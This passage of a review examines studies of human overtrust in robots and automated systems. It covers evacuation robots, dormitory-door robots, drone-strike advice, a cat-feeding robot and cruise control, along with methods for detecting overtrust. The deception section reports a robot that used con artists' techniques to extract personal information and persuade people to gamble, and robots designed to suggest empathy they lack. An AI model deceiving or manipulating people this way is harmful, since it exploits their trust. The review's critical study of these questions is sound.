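This makes it puzzling that everyone in the smoke-filled building followed the robot. Robinette and colleagues point out that virtual and physical emergencies are both hard to make realistic, so it isn't clear which is the better guide to real behaviour. The choices also differed. The virtual robot had already failed at the job it was about to repeat, and participants decided before entering the maze. The physical robot had done a different job badly, and participants had to decide while an alarm sounded, though they knew a way out and people in the maze didn't.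 Any of these differences might explain the results, so the contrast doesn't support the idea that people follow faulty robots whatever the circumstances.

Later studies have extended this work without repeating the 2016 experiment. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd if it explained itself. Whether this was overtrust depends on whether the explanation gave them a good reason to follow the robot. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues filmed 14 people in physical evacuations to build models that predict how evacuees move. These models can help engineers plan a route, but they don't include what the evacuees believed.

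### Odd requests and a dormitory door

In 2015, Maha Salem and colleagues tested whether people would carry out strange requests from a home robot, such as throwing away private letters or pouring orange juice into a flower pot. They treated compliance as trust. Robinette and colleagues report that participants did what the robot asked even after it had made errors. But according to Booth and colleagues, participants were less likely to comply if they couldn't undo the result, and none carried out tasks that breached digital privacy.

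Pouring juice into a plant pot at a robot's request is weak evidence of overtrust on any of the three accounts, because a guest may be playing along without believing that the robot knows anything about plants. Her greater caution about irreversible actions suggests that she is considering what she could lose, as the risk account requires.

Booth and colleagues avoided the problem of trust in the experimenters by testing people who had no prior contact with them. They placed a remotely controlled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it in. The study involved 108 people in 72 trials. People on their own let the robot in 3 out of 16 times, and groups did so 10 out of 14 times. When the robot carried a box of cookies and claimed to be making a delivery, 16 of 21 individuals let it in.

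"Piggybacking Robots", a study in which a robot asked people to let it into a university dormitory, defines overtrust as the belief that a robot will neither deceive a person nor put her at risk. It also counts every successful entry as overtrust. These two standards conflict when people help a robot they suspect is dangerous. In 15 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. Anyone who seriously suspected a bomb thought the robot might put her at risk, so by the paper's definition she didn't overtrust it.

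Under Wagner and colleagues' risk account, the participant may or may not have overtrusted the robot. She might have put the chance of a bomb at one in a million, which could be a fair estimate, or she might have failed to consider what an explosion would do. Some participants may also have thought of bombs only when the interviewer later asked what had worried them. It would have helped to ask each participant how likely a bomb had seemed when they were at the door.

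People also weren't relying on the robot for much, except those who thought it was bringing cookies. One participant helped it only so that she could share a video on Snapchat. Others may have been polite or assumed that somebody else would deal with any threat. Booth and colleagues found that people with more trust in autonomous systems in general were more likely to help, with a correlation of .38. But they also cite a US government report in which undercover agents got into restricted airport areas by following employees in 71 of 75 attempts. The experiment didn't include a human stranger at the same dormitory door, so we can't tell how much of the result is specific to robots.

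To check whether people ignored the security risk, the experimenters also had the robot ask to be let out. People on their own let it out in 4 of 10 trials, about twice the rate for letting it in. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a real difference could easily go undetected in so few trials.

*Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game people played with a humanoid robot. In one version of the first move, two bricks had the highest possible value, one visible to the player and one hidden. When the robot indicated the hidden brick, people chose it about 30 per cent of the time, although it couldn't have been worth more than the one they could see. The paper attributes this to overtrust, but acknowledges that players may have wanted to be nice to the robot.

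### Random advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) fixed the quality of the robot's advice in advance, which makes it easier to tell when people relied on it too much. In their first experiment, 135 participants acted as drone operators. On each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

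Participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. The robot disagreed at random, so they would on average have done better to ignore it. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. If they had changed the same share of answers at random, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent.

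This is good evidence of overreliance, judged by the robot's actual ability. But the participants couldn't know that its advice was random. The robot said it was programmed to process images but could make mistakes, and nobody told them which answers had been right. Switching to the robot's answer is the best choice for anyone who thinks the robot is right more often than she is. A participant who thought the robot was right 80 per cent of the time and she was right 72 per cent of the time would be overrating only the robot. One who put the robot at 55 per cent and herself at 50 would mainly be underrating herself.

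To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed each participant's estimate of both success rates. They did ask participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Initial confidence averaged about 49 among those who switched to the robot's answer and 66 among those who kept their own after it disagreed. Confidence hardly changed after switching, so those who switched seem to have followed the robot while still doubting that it was right.

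People who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as evidence that participants thought the robot was competent and weren't merely deferring to it. This is reasonable, but they collected the ratings after the task, and someone who has deferred to a robot several times may rate it more highly to justify doing so.

The study can't show that anyone underestimated the danger, because everyone knew that no real missile would be fired. Participants do seem to have taken the task seriously, since they were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. In a second experiment with virtual robots, most people also changed their answers when the robot disagreed, and participants trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

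People seem less willing to defer to robots on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none reported following it blindly. Few people would admit to following a robot blindly, so these reports are only weak evidence that nobody did. But the study suggests that a person can rely on a robot to recognize a target without trusting its judgement about whether to attack.

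### A robot that contradicts a patient's memory

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video of a family healthcare robot. The robot tells a fictional user that it is 4 pm and time to take her medicine, but she remembers that the right time is 5 pm. When asked what they would do in her place, 113 viewers said they would take the medicine at 4 and 53 said they would wait until 5. The result didn't depend significantly on how sociable the robot was or how fully it explained itself.

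Wang and colleagues see a tendency towards overtrust in these answers, but the scenario doesn't establish who was right. Preferring the robot could be good judgement, because a stored schedule may well be more reliable than memory, and the viewers had only a fictional person's memory to weigh against it. Of the 63 viewers who thought the user had most likely made the mistake, 87 per cent sided with the robot, which is consistent with that belief.

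More worryingly, 16 of the 35 viewers who blamed a malfunction or another problem with the robot would still have taken the medicine at 4, as would 12 of the 35 who thought someone else had changed its settings. These 28 people apparently planned to act on information they thought was probably wrong. Some may have reasoned that an hour would make no difference, which is true of many medicines. Whether they underestimated the risk depends on the medicine and on what they thought would happen if they took it early. They might also answer differently if they had to swallow a real pill.

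On the study's detailed trust questionnaire, people who sided with the robot didn't rate it significantly higher than those who sided with the user's memory. The two groups' average ratings for trust in its performance were 4.68 and 4.25 on a scale from 0 to 7. Neither figure can show that trust was excessive, because nobody specified how often the robot was right.

### What a study has to measure

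Claiming overtrust requires comparing a person with a standard, and most of these experiments provide only one side of that comparison. The table shows what each main study established.

| Experiment | How good the robot was | What people thought of it | How well they would do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire evacuation | A hidden operator decided | Reasons given afterwards | They knew an exit, but not whether fire blocked it |
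| Virtual mazes | Fixed, and the same in both rounds | Whether they said they trusted it | About half survived, or earned 50 cents |
| Dormitory door | Not applicable | General trust in autonomous systems | Not applicable |
| Drone simulation | Right half of the time | Rating of its intelligence | Right 72% of the time |
| Healthcare robot | Not specified | Trust questionnaire | Not specified |

To show overtrust in the capability sense, researchers must measure how often each person expects the robot to succeed in the situation she faces and test how often it does. Under the risk definition, they must also measure how much harm she thinks a failure would do and establish whether she believed the danger was real. To show misplaced reliance, they don't need her opinion of the robot, but they must establish what else she could have done and what she could have known about her chances.

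In an evacuation study, an experimenter could stop a random half of the participants as soon as they open the door and ask whether they think the fire is real, how many times in 100 the robot would point to a usable exit, and how likely they are to get out by the marked door. The other half would carry on and choose whether to follow the robot. Because the halves are chosen at random, the answers from the first are a fair guide to what the second believed. Asking these questions before the evacuation would give the surprise away, and asking them afterwards invites people to justify what they did.

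Suppose a robot points to a usable exit 60 times in 100, and the marked door is usable 85 times in 100. An experimenter stops some participants before they choose an exit and asks them to estimate both figures. If they believe the fire is real and estimate 90 for the robot and 85 for the door, they overtrust the robot, which would explain why the other participants follow it. If they estimate 60 for the robot and 40 for the door, they judge the robot correctly but underestimate the door, and a better exit sign would help them more than a warning about robots. If most of them say the fire is obviously fake, the experiment has measured only compliance.

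## How overtrust develops

Most participants in these experiments had known the robot for only a few minutes. People who use a machine for weeks see much more of what it can do, but Ullrich and colleagues argue that regular use can still lead to overtrust, because users have few chances to discover the limits of a machine that almost always works.

### Why success might lead to overtrust

In one model, engineers design a system for certain tasks and conditions, with some margin for unusual ones. Most situations users meet are close to average, so the system usually succeeds. Each success adds to a user's trust until that trust exceeds what the system can do. The user then becomes more likely to use the system where it isn't suitable, for example by switching on an autopilot on a winding mountain road, and failures become more likely.

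Success alone doesn't explain why trust would exceed capability in this way, which Ullrich and colleagues think is inevitable. Suppose a visitor follows the guide robot through clear corridors every day, and it succeeds on 99 per cent of trips. If she judges it by what she sees, her estimate of its success rate will correctly settle near 99 per cent.

Her trust becomes excessive if she expects the robot to do equally well in smoke, where it succeeds on only 60 per cent of trips. Ullrich and colleagues illustrate this mistake with a mother who doesn't hold her child's hand beside a road because the child has never run into the street. The child may understand the danger or may simply never have seen a ball roll across the road, and the mother can't tell which from their past walks, however many were safe.

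Her trust may also be slightly too high because she hasn't yet seen a failure. If 100 visitors each make 20 trips through clear corridors, about 82 of them will see no failures. If they all estimate the robot's success rate from their own trips, those 82 will estimate 100 per cent, one point above the true rate of 99 per cent. The other 18 will estimate 95 per cent or lower. The average estimate is right, but most visitors overtrust the robot a little and a few distrust it by several points.

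A user could correct her estimate by testing the machine at its limits, but Ullrich and colleagues argue that people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. They cite a well-known puzzle with four cards, showing A, D, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose A and 4, and only about 4 per cent choose the right answer, A and 7. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. Similarly, a driver who wants to know whether her car brakes for stationary vehicles learns nothing by following moving ones for another week, but she has good reason not to test it on a stationary one, because she could crash.

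### A robot that feeds the cat

To see how trust grows, Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine going on a 28-day safari and leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot. Each day, participants chose between a day safari, which offered jungle pictures and interesting facts, and a dull drive to a village, where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat and call for help if it hadn't. The cat could survive two and a half days without food.

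The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth. The cat died if the participant went on safari on those days. The table shows the average results, with trust on a scale from 0 to 10. The last two rows are calculated from the number of checks.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
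| Checks during the week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Successful feedings seen so far | 0 | about 3 | about 6 | about 8 | – |
| Estimated success rate from those feedings | 50% | 80% | 88% | 90% | – |

Trust rose and checks became less frequent until the robot failed, and 64 of the 110 cats died, or 58.2 per cent.

The averages don't show how much people differed in when or how often they checked. If everyone had kept checking at the week-three rate on randomly chosen days, only about 30 per cent would have missed all three faulty days. Even if missing the first two had been enough to kill the cat, only 45 per cent would have lost theirs. Some participants must have checked often and others hardly ever, or people must have bunched their checks. Comparing the week-three trust ratings of participants whose cats died and those whose cats survived would help show whether trust explains the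 difference in outcomes.

Before the trip, participants had also watched a video in which the robot prepared food well or badly, and read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. The video had a large effect at first. Average trust was 6.5 among people who had seen the robot succeed and 3.5 among those who had seen it fail. By week three, the gap had narrowed, with averages of 8.2 and 7.3. The reviews had a smaller effect. Initial trust averaged 5.3 among people who had read good reviews and 4.7 among those who had read bad ones, and this difference disappeared once they had used the robot. After the failure, average trust was lower among those who had read good reviews (2.98) than among the others (3.87), perhaps because they had expected more of the robot.

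Neither the video nor the reviews had a significant effect on how often people checked or how many cats died, although 64 per cent of cats died after a good demonstration and 52 per cent after a bad one. With a sample of this size, that result is compatible with no true difference or with one of up to about 30 percentage points. The study shows that first impressions fade from people's trust ratings, but it doesn't rule out an effect on behaviour.

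### Did the participants overtrust the robot?

Ullrich and colleagues count participants who skipped the check as overtrusting the robot. Whether those participants trusted it too much depends on what they could have concluded from its record.

Laplace's rule estimates a probability from a short record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones. After 21 faultless days, it gives a success rate of 22/23, or about 96 per cent. However, a robot that failed on 13 per cent of days would still have about a 5 per cent chance of working for 21 days in a row, so at 95 per cent confidence the record rules out only daily failure rates above about 13 per cent. Someone who knew this record could reasonably be confident that the robot would work the next day, but not that it would never fail.

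Participants had less evidence than this, because they saw the feeding results only on days when they checked. By the end of week three, the average participant had seen about eight successes. Laplace's rule then gives an estimated 90 per cent chance of success, though her observations are also compatible with daily failure rates of up to 31 per cent. Her estimate would have risen steeply in the first week and slowly afterwards, as the trust ratings did. The ratings and estimates are on different scales, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared, but the growth of trust looks much like ordinary learning. Participants' trust was also at least partly warranted, since a less reliable robot would have earned less of it.

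Whether it was safe to stop checking depends on how long a fault lasts, which a participant cannot learn from any run of successes. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 23 chance of failing each day. If each day's result is independent, the chance of three failures in a row during week four is about 1 in 2,500, so never checking carries very little risk. But a jammed machine usually stays jammed until someone fixes it. In that case, there is about a one in five chance that a fault in the first five days will leave the cat without food for three days. A participant could therefore judge the robot's daily reliability correctly and still greatly underestimate the danger to the cat. She would overtrust the robot under Wagner and colleagues' risk account, but hardly under Lee and See's capability account.

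Ullrich and colleagues concede that their design could be called "unfair", since anyone would trust a machine that had worked so many times. They reply that real users are in the same position, because failures are rare and each one affects a single user while everyone else sees only successes. They compare this to skiing safely in an avalanche area many times and then getting killed one day. Their reply defends the scenario as realistic, but it doesn't show that the participants trusted the machine too much.

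The cat was also imaginary. Participants said they had behaved much as they would in reality, but people may not be good at predicting how they would treat their own pet. Among participants who owned a pet, 51 per cent lost the cat, compared with 63 per cent of the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The study supports the claim that success raises trust. It doesn't test whether people then use a system for harder tasks, because the robot had the same job in week four as in week one.

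### Drivers who let the car brake

Itoh varied the task's difficulty in his simulator experiment. Twelve drivers used adaptive cruise control on a simulated expressway for 70 drives each over four days. Every drive ended at the back of a traffic jam. The system could brake at up to 0.25 G, and it ignored stationary vehicles. Itoh told the drivers that its braking had a limit but not what the limit was, and he did not mention stationary vehicles.

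| What the vehicle in front did | Could the system cope? | Drives per person | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked at 0.1 G | yes | 42 | none reported |
| Braked at 0.2 G | yes | 18 | none reported |
| Braked at 0.35 G | no | 7 | 3 in 84 drives |
| Changed lanes at 50 km/h, revealing a stopped queue | no | 2 | 0 in 24 drives |
| Changed lanes at 100 km/h, revealing a stopped queue | no | 1 | 1 in 12 drives |

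Four drivers crashed once each. Video recordings showed that they were awake, undistracted and looking ahead, so the usual explanation, inattention, doesn't fit. They seem to have seen the danger approaching and waited too long for the car to brake.

Itoh concludes that all four drivers relied on the system too much. In an interview after the crash, the driver who hit the stopped queue said they had expected the car to slow down to some extent. This is direct, though retrospective, evidence of a false belief. The beliefs of the three who crashed behind a hard-braking vehicle are less clear. They may have thought the system could brake hard enough, or they may not have realized in time how hard the vehicle in front was braking, since a driver looking straight at a car can't tell whether it is slowing at 0.2 or 0.35 G.

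The simulator made this harder than it might be on the road, because the system gave no signal when it reached its braking limit. Itoh left out the signal so that drivers would not simply react to it. Real systems may warn the driver at that point, so he says it is unclear whether the same overtrust would occur on real roads.

The driver who hit the queue had already met a stopped queue twice in earlier drives and braked in time. Those drives did not correct the false belief because the driver braked too early to find out whether the car would have braked by itself. Itoh suggests that the belief came from watching the system slow down many times for vehicles that were stopping, which looks very similar to slowing down for one that has already stopped.

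### The ripple effect

Itoh proposes that when a system succeeds in easy situations, people also trust it more in harder situations they have never experienced. He calls this the ripple effect. If the effect exists, it would explain how well-founded trust in ordinary conditions leads to overtrust in unusual ones, a step that Ullrich and colleagues' model needs.

His results fit this idea. Two drivers were never willing to rely on the cruise control and braked as soon as the vehicle in front slowed down. Most of the others left the braking to the system for longer and longer in the easiest drives. The three who crashed when the vehicle in front braked hard had tended to brake later than other drivers when it braked gently. When drivers braked late in a 0.2 G drive, they also tended to brake late in the next 0.35 G drive, with a correlation of .54.

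The effect of a failure seemed to carry over in the same way. After a crash or near miss, drivers braked earlier for at least the next several 0.35 G drives, and also in the 0.2 G drive that came straight afterwards. The driver who later hit the stopped queue had gradually come to rely on the system, with no crash or near miss as a warning. Itoh thinks the other three drivers might also have hit the queue if they had met it before their own crashes.

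A simpler explanation for much of this is that some people brake late whatever the situation. Their braking would then be correlated across easy and hard drives even if success in one had no effect on trust in the other. The statistical comparisons are also weaker than they look, because they appear to count every drive as separate evidence, although all the drives came from the same 12 people. Itoh says he has not verified the ripple effect quantitatively. He and two colleagues had reported similar effects in a very simple process-control experiment in 2003, but he considered it unclear whether they would occur in realistic driving.

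An experimenter could test the idea by randomly assigning half the drivers to 50 easy drives and the other half to five, then comparing how late they brake the first time the vehicle in front stops hard. Because of the random assignment, drivers' general habits could not explain a consistent difference between the groups.

Itoh considers the ripple effect natural because people also judge each other this way. A supervisor who sees a new employee do an easy job well may give them a harder one, which usually makes sense because people improve with practice. But a month of gentle braking doesn't improve a cruise control system's ability to brake hard. A software update might, but the driver's experience with the old version wouldn't show that.

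If unbroken success causes overtrust, occasional harmless failures might prevent it, as the effect of near misses on Itoh's drivers suggests. Ullrich and colleagues consider a coffee machine that deliberately pours too much water every third time so that its owner keeps an eye on it. They doubt this is practical, because it would annoy users and damage the manufacturer's reputation, and they suggest subtler signs of imperfection, such as faulty grammar in a system that talks. But a driver couldn't learn from faulty grammar how the system handles stationary vehicles, and she might trust it less everywhere, including where it works well.

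### Trust over repeated encounters

*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) describes how a person's trust changes as she works with a robot. (De Visser is not the Visser who surveyed trust in AI systems.) She predicts how the robot will perform, and adjusts her trust when the result differs from her prediction. This is close to Ullrich and colleagues' model, but it is broader because the robot can also act to change her trust. If the robot predicts that it will fail, it can lower her expectations beforehand, which de Visser and colleagues call dampening. If it has already failed, it can try to repair her trust with an explanation or an apology.

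In one theory of trust between people and robots, each encounter adds to or subtracts from relationship equity, a running balance of goodwill between the person and the robot. The idea comes from research on couples, in which partners with a long record of positive exchanges cope better with an occasional hostile one. A person with a large positive balance should be less disturbed by a small failure and see less need for formal rules about checking the robot's work.

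Goodwill toward a system may also lead to overtrust. In Ullrich and colleagues' model, a user overtrusts a system because she hasn't seen it fail. If goodwill works as de Visser and colleagues expect, she could see a failure and give it too little weight. A nurse who has worked happily with a medicine robot for a year might excuse a wrong label as a one-off when it is the first sign of a worn scanner.

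The pet-feeding results show no sign that earlier good service protected trust. When the feeder failed after three weeks of perfect service, trust fell to 3.4, well below its starting level of 5.0, and it fell furthest among people who had read good reviews. This isn't a fair test, however, because the failure was serious. The feeder missed three feedings and the cat died. Trust in automated cars can recover quickly after a malfunction that does no harm. De Visser and colleagues present their theory as propositions for researchers to test and report no experiment of their own.

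Another model classifies trust by its source. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*, reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers and found three layers of variation in trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the person's own state. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, either from other people or from using it.

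In the pet-feeding study, the video and reviews affected what participants had learned before the trip, and the feeding results affected what they learned during it. The study therefore shows how one layer of trust changes with experience, but excessive trust could come from any layer. One participant might start out trusting machines too much in general, while another might trust the robot more on a day when she is tired and doesn't want to make the journey.

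The layers also cover cases that the success-based explanation leaves out. The people who followed the robot in the 2016 fire evacuation experiment had almost no experience with it, and it had already guided half of them badly. If they overtrusted it, a long run of successes can't explain why. Their trust would have to come from their general attitude to machines, the pressure of the moment, or what the robot looked like and said about itself.

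### Human-like robots

A human-like appearance is another proposed cause of overtrust. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021) tested how human-likeness combines with other reasons for trust. They showed 155 people a video of about a minute in which a robot played four rounds of a shell game, guessing which of three shells hid a small object. The robot guessed right three times in some versions and once in others. It was either called Pepper, spoke, and pointed at its choice, or had no name and displayed its answers on a tablet. In a second experiment with 157 people, the researchers varied how well the robot's intentions matched the human player's instead of how well it played.

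Viewers trusted the robot more when it played well and when its intentions matched the player's. Giving it a name, a voice and gestures did not significantly change either effect. How human the robot seemed to each viewer did affect how strongly their impressions of its competence and warmth were related to how trustworthy they found it. But the researchers did not assign those impressions, so it is hard to know what caused what. Someone who has decided that a robot is trustworthy may start to see it as more human.

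The experiment isn't strong evidence that appearance is unimportant, because it compared a human-like robot with a somewhat more human-like one. Both versions had Pepper's head, face and arms. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation, people trusted the most human-like robot slightly more than the least human-like one. Neither result shows that human-likeness makes trust excessive, since a difference in trust between two robots doesn't show which level is right.

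The effect of competence in the shell game shows how little evidence people need to trust a robot more. A robot that guesses at random gets at least three of four rounds right about one time in nine. Viewers who took three correct answers as a sign of skill were probably right to trust that robot more than one that had been right only once, but they would have been unwise to trust it very much.

Aroyo and colleagues argue that human-likeness could also reduce overtrust. People who think of machines as objective and infallible may expect a more human robot to make mistakes, as people do. But they might also credit it with good intentions. A patient could then stop assuming that the robot's advice is always correct, but tell it things she would never tell a more machine-like robot. The argument comes from a workshop and a review of earlier research, so it is a reason to test the two effects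 separately but not evidence for either.

### Deception and marketing

Human-likeness can be deceptive when it suggests abilities that a robot lacks. Aroyo and colleagues give the example of a robot whose designers want people to believe that it feels empathy. They also describe the robot Pepper, whose small random eye and hand movements can give the impression that it follows what is going on. Overtrust depends on what the user concludes, whether or not the designers intend to mislead anyone.

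A robot can also deceive people about the world, for example by giving a false weather forecast. This can harm people who already trust the robot, but it doesn't necessarily make them trust it more. Aroyo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robot used con artists' techniques to obtain personal information from participants and persuade them to gamble money. The experiment shows that a robot can exploit people's trust. Showing that deception creates overtrust would require comparing a robot that exaggerates its abilities with an identical one that describes them honestly.

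Researchers may also create false impressions. In many experiments, as in the fire evacuation, a hidden operator controls the robot while participants believe it is acting by itself. Aroyo and colleagues warn that this can lead people to overestimate what robots can do. A participant who talks with a robot controlled by a hidden operator may later expect the same fluency from an autonomous robot in a hospital.

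The commercial motive is more obvious in marketing. Ullrich and colleagues describe Tesla customers in China who reported that sales staff had taken their hands off the wheel to show what the car could do. The driver who hit a parked car there had believed his car was self-driving because of the company's promotion. These reports make it plausible that marketing contributes to overtrust, but they come from people who noticed a problem, and the driver may have had a reason to blame the company for his accident.

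The pet-feeding study suggests that marketing is likely to matter most before people have used a robot. A successful demonstration had a large effect on people who had not yet used the robot and a small one after three weeks of use. A hotel guest who meets an evacuation robot only once, during a fire, has no earlier experience with it. Experience may also fail to correct a false claim about what a system is for. If a salesman tells a driver that her cruise control stops for stationary cars, months of driving behind moving traffic will give her no reason to doubt him.

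### Wishful thinking

People may also trust a machine because they want it to be reliable. Ullrich and colleagues draw on dissonance theory, the idea that people try to make their beliefs match their actions. A participant who wants to go on safari but worries about the cat can resolve the conflict by staying to check on the robot or by deciding that it never fails. That belief becomes more attractive the more she wants to go.

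If so, her trust results partly from her decision to rely on the robot, and her trust could rise even on a day when she doesn't see it.

The pet-feeding study can't distinguish wishful thinking from learning. Trust rose as people went on more safaris, but by then they had also seen more successful feedings. Participants said they preferred the safaris to the car journeys, which confirms that they had a motive for wishful thinking but not that this motive affected their beliefs.

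An experimenter could separate the two by showing everyone the same eight successful feedings and varying only what participants could do instead of making the car journey to check on the robot. Some could go on a safari, and others could spend a day at the hotel that was as dull as the journey. If both groups rated the robot equally likely to work the next day but the safari group checked less often, that group would be accepting more risk for a better reward. If the safari group also rated the robot more likely to work, their wish to go would have changed what they believed about it.

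## How overtrust could be detected before harm

Before a robot can warn someone who overtrusts it, it needs an estimate of her trust, an estimate of its own capability in the present situation, and a rule for comparing the two. Different rules can give different answers. The visitor in the smoke trusts the guide robot at 95 per cent, but its capability there is 60 per cent. Subtracting capability from trust gives 35 points of overtrust, which calls for a warning. Under a rule that compares the robot with her alternatives, however, she is not overtrusting it, because she would do even worse alone, and a warning might make her abandon her best option.

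Liu and Hiraoka explain why neither a driver nor her car can easily detect overtrust as it happens. The driver doesn't fully know which situations the car can't handle, and the car can't observe her trust because trust is a state of mind. She may realize afterwards that she trusted the car too much, but that is too late to prevent a crash. Liu and Hiraoka therefore propose combining a system that estimates the driver's trust with one that predicts whether the car can handle the road ahead.

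### Questionnaires

The simplest way to estimate trust is to ask people about it. Of the 96 studies that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, 16 used a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, which treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people, who watched and rated interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. A single scale didn't fit their answers, but separate scales for trust and distrust fitted better.

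A score that combines trust and distrust can hide differences that matter for detecting overtrust. A visitor who strongly trusts a robot guide but is also suspicious of it may get the same middling score as a visitor who has hardly any opinion of it, but only the suspicious visitor is likely to keep checking where the robot is taking her.

Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale has 40 questions about the person, the robot and the surroundings, and can be given before and after an interaction. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) used a 14-question version in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*. The average score was 44 before the experiment and 50.7 after people worked with a robot that adapted to their estimated trust. Neither score shows whether people trusted the robot too much, because points on the scale don't correspond to success rates.

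A 14-question survey is too long to answer in an emergency, so researchers who want frequent readings use one or two questions. In Goroza and colleagues' sorting game, players regularly rate their trust in both the robot and their own ability, which helps distinguish people who overrate the robot from those who underrate themselves. Wischnewski and colleagues caution that improvised single questions are less reliable than validated scales, so questionnaires suit training better than emergencies.

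### Braking, checking and looking

People's behaviour can be recorded continuously without interrupting them. In Itoh's simulator, the drivers who crashed when the vehicle ahead braked hard had already tended to brake late when it braked gently, so a record of their braking might have revealed a problem before the crash. Liu and Hiraoka suggest pointing a camera at the driver's foot. Their example is an older cruise control that can slow the car but not stop it. The camera would record the foot from when the vehicle in front starts to slow until the car reaches the system's minimum operating speed. If the driver hasn't moved her foot towards the brake by then, she may be expecting the car to stop by itself.

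If the car slows from 100 to 30 km/h at 0.2 G, for example, the camera has about ten seconds to record the driver's foot. But if the vehicle in front changes lanes and reveals a stationary queue, nothing ahead has slowed down, so there is no such period for checking whether the driver is ready.

Goroza and colleagues list other behaviours that researchers have used as signs of trust, including how often people delegate a task, intervene or verify the result, and how long they take to decide or respond. For language models, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording whether users open the sources and ask follow-up questions. Users who rely heavily on a model and verify little may be overrelying on it, even if its answers have been right so far. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) likewise proposes that a robot monitor whether a person is double-checking its work.

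All of these signs have other explanations, such as habit, sleepiness or a heavy workload. Comparing each person with her past behaviour removes some ambiguity. It would identify a nurse who checked every syringe in January and one in five by June, though it wouldn't show why she had changed. It would also miss a hotel guest who overtrusts a robot from the moment she meets it.

Gaze and physiological signals might reveal what a person's actions don't. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* says that physiological signals indicate stress or arousal, and mentions experiments that used the skin's electrical activity as a sign of trust, but warns that no single signal is perfectly reliable. Such signals seem better suited to detecting distrust than overtrust, because a person who distrusts a robot may be tense, while one who overtrusts it may be as calm as someone who trusts it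 correctly.

Combining signals seems to work better than using one alone. *PPTP* (2025) used heart, skin and muscle signals, and a measure of how well the person and robot were working together, to classify people's trust during construction tasks. Its classifier was right more than 80 per cent of the time with three levels of trust and 74.3 per cent of the time with seven. If the levels were equally common, guessing would be right about 33 and 14 per cent of the time. This is promising for measuring trust, but even a perfect classifier of this kind would not show whether "high" trust was too high for the robot in question.

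Wagner and colleagues propose that robots model the behaviour, emotions and attention of the people they work with. A self-driving car, for example, might need to recognize that its driver is distracted. The researchers accept that such predictions can be wrong but think the predictions could help to detect and prevent overtrust. However, a camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures how closely the driver is monitoring the car, so it is more likely to detect complacency than overtrust.

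Attention monitoring also has the clearest record of any method outside the laboratory, which shows that detection alone may achieve little. George McGee's Tesla repeatedly locked him out of Autopilot for inattention in the months before his fatal crash, but he could often switch it back on.

### Models that treat trust as a hidden state

Computer models can estimate trust by combining several weak signs of it. One of the first for robots, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), treats trust as a hidden quantity and updates its estimate as the person and robot work together. According to *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), the model's inputs are whether the robot succeeded, whether the person intervened, whether the person reported that their trust rose, fell or stayed the same, and their rating of their trust from 0 to 1.

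Mangalindan and colleagues use a simpler model in which trust is either high or low. Participants supervised a simulated robot that picked objects off grocery shelves. It succeeded 97 per cent of the time with easy objects and 75 per cent of the time with hard ones, which had obstacles in front of them. Participants could let the robot continue, or interrupt it and pick the object themselves with a joystick. The researchers fitted the model to 71 trials from each of 33 people, after excluding six who had paid too little attention or hadn't followed the instructions.

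The model estimates that people start with high trust 82 per cent of the time. When the robot attempts a hard object, people with high trust let it carry on 94 per cent of the time, and those with low trust do so 43 per cent of the time. For an easy object, the figures are 100 and 97 per cent. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, can be used to calculate how much each choice reveals about a new participant's trust.

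| What she does on her first trial | Probability that her trust is high |
|---|---|
| Before she has done anything | 82% |
| Lets the robot try an easy object | 82% |
| Lets the robot try a hard object | 91% |
| Interrupts the robot at a hard object | 32% |

Nearly everyone lets a robot do an easy job, so this choice shows almost nothing about how much a person trusts it. A monitoring system in a car would have the same problem on an empty motorway, and might be able to measure how much the driver trusts the car only when the road became dangerous.

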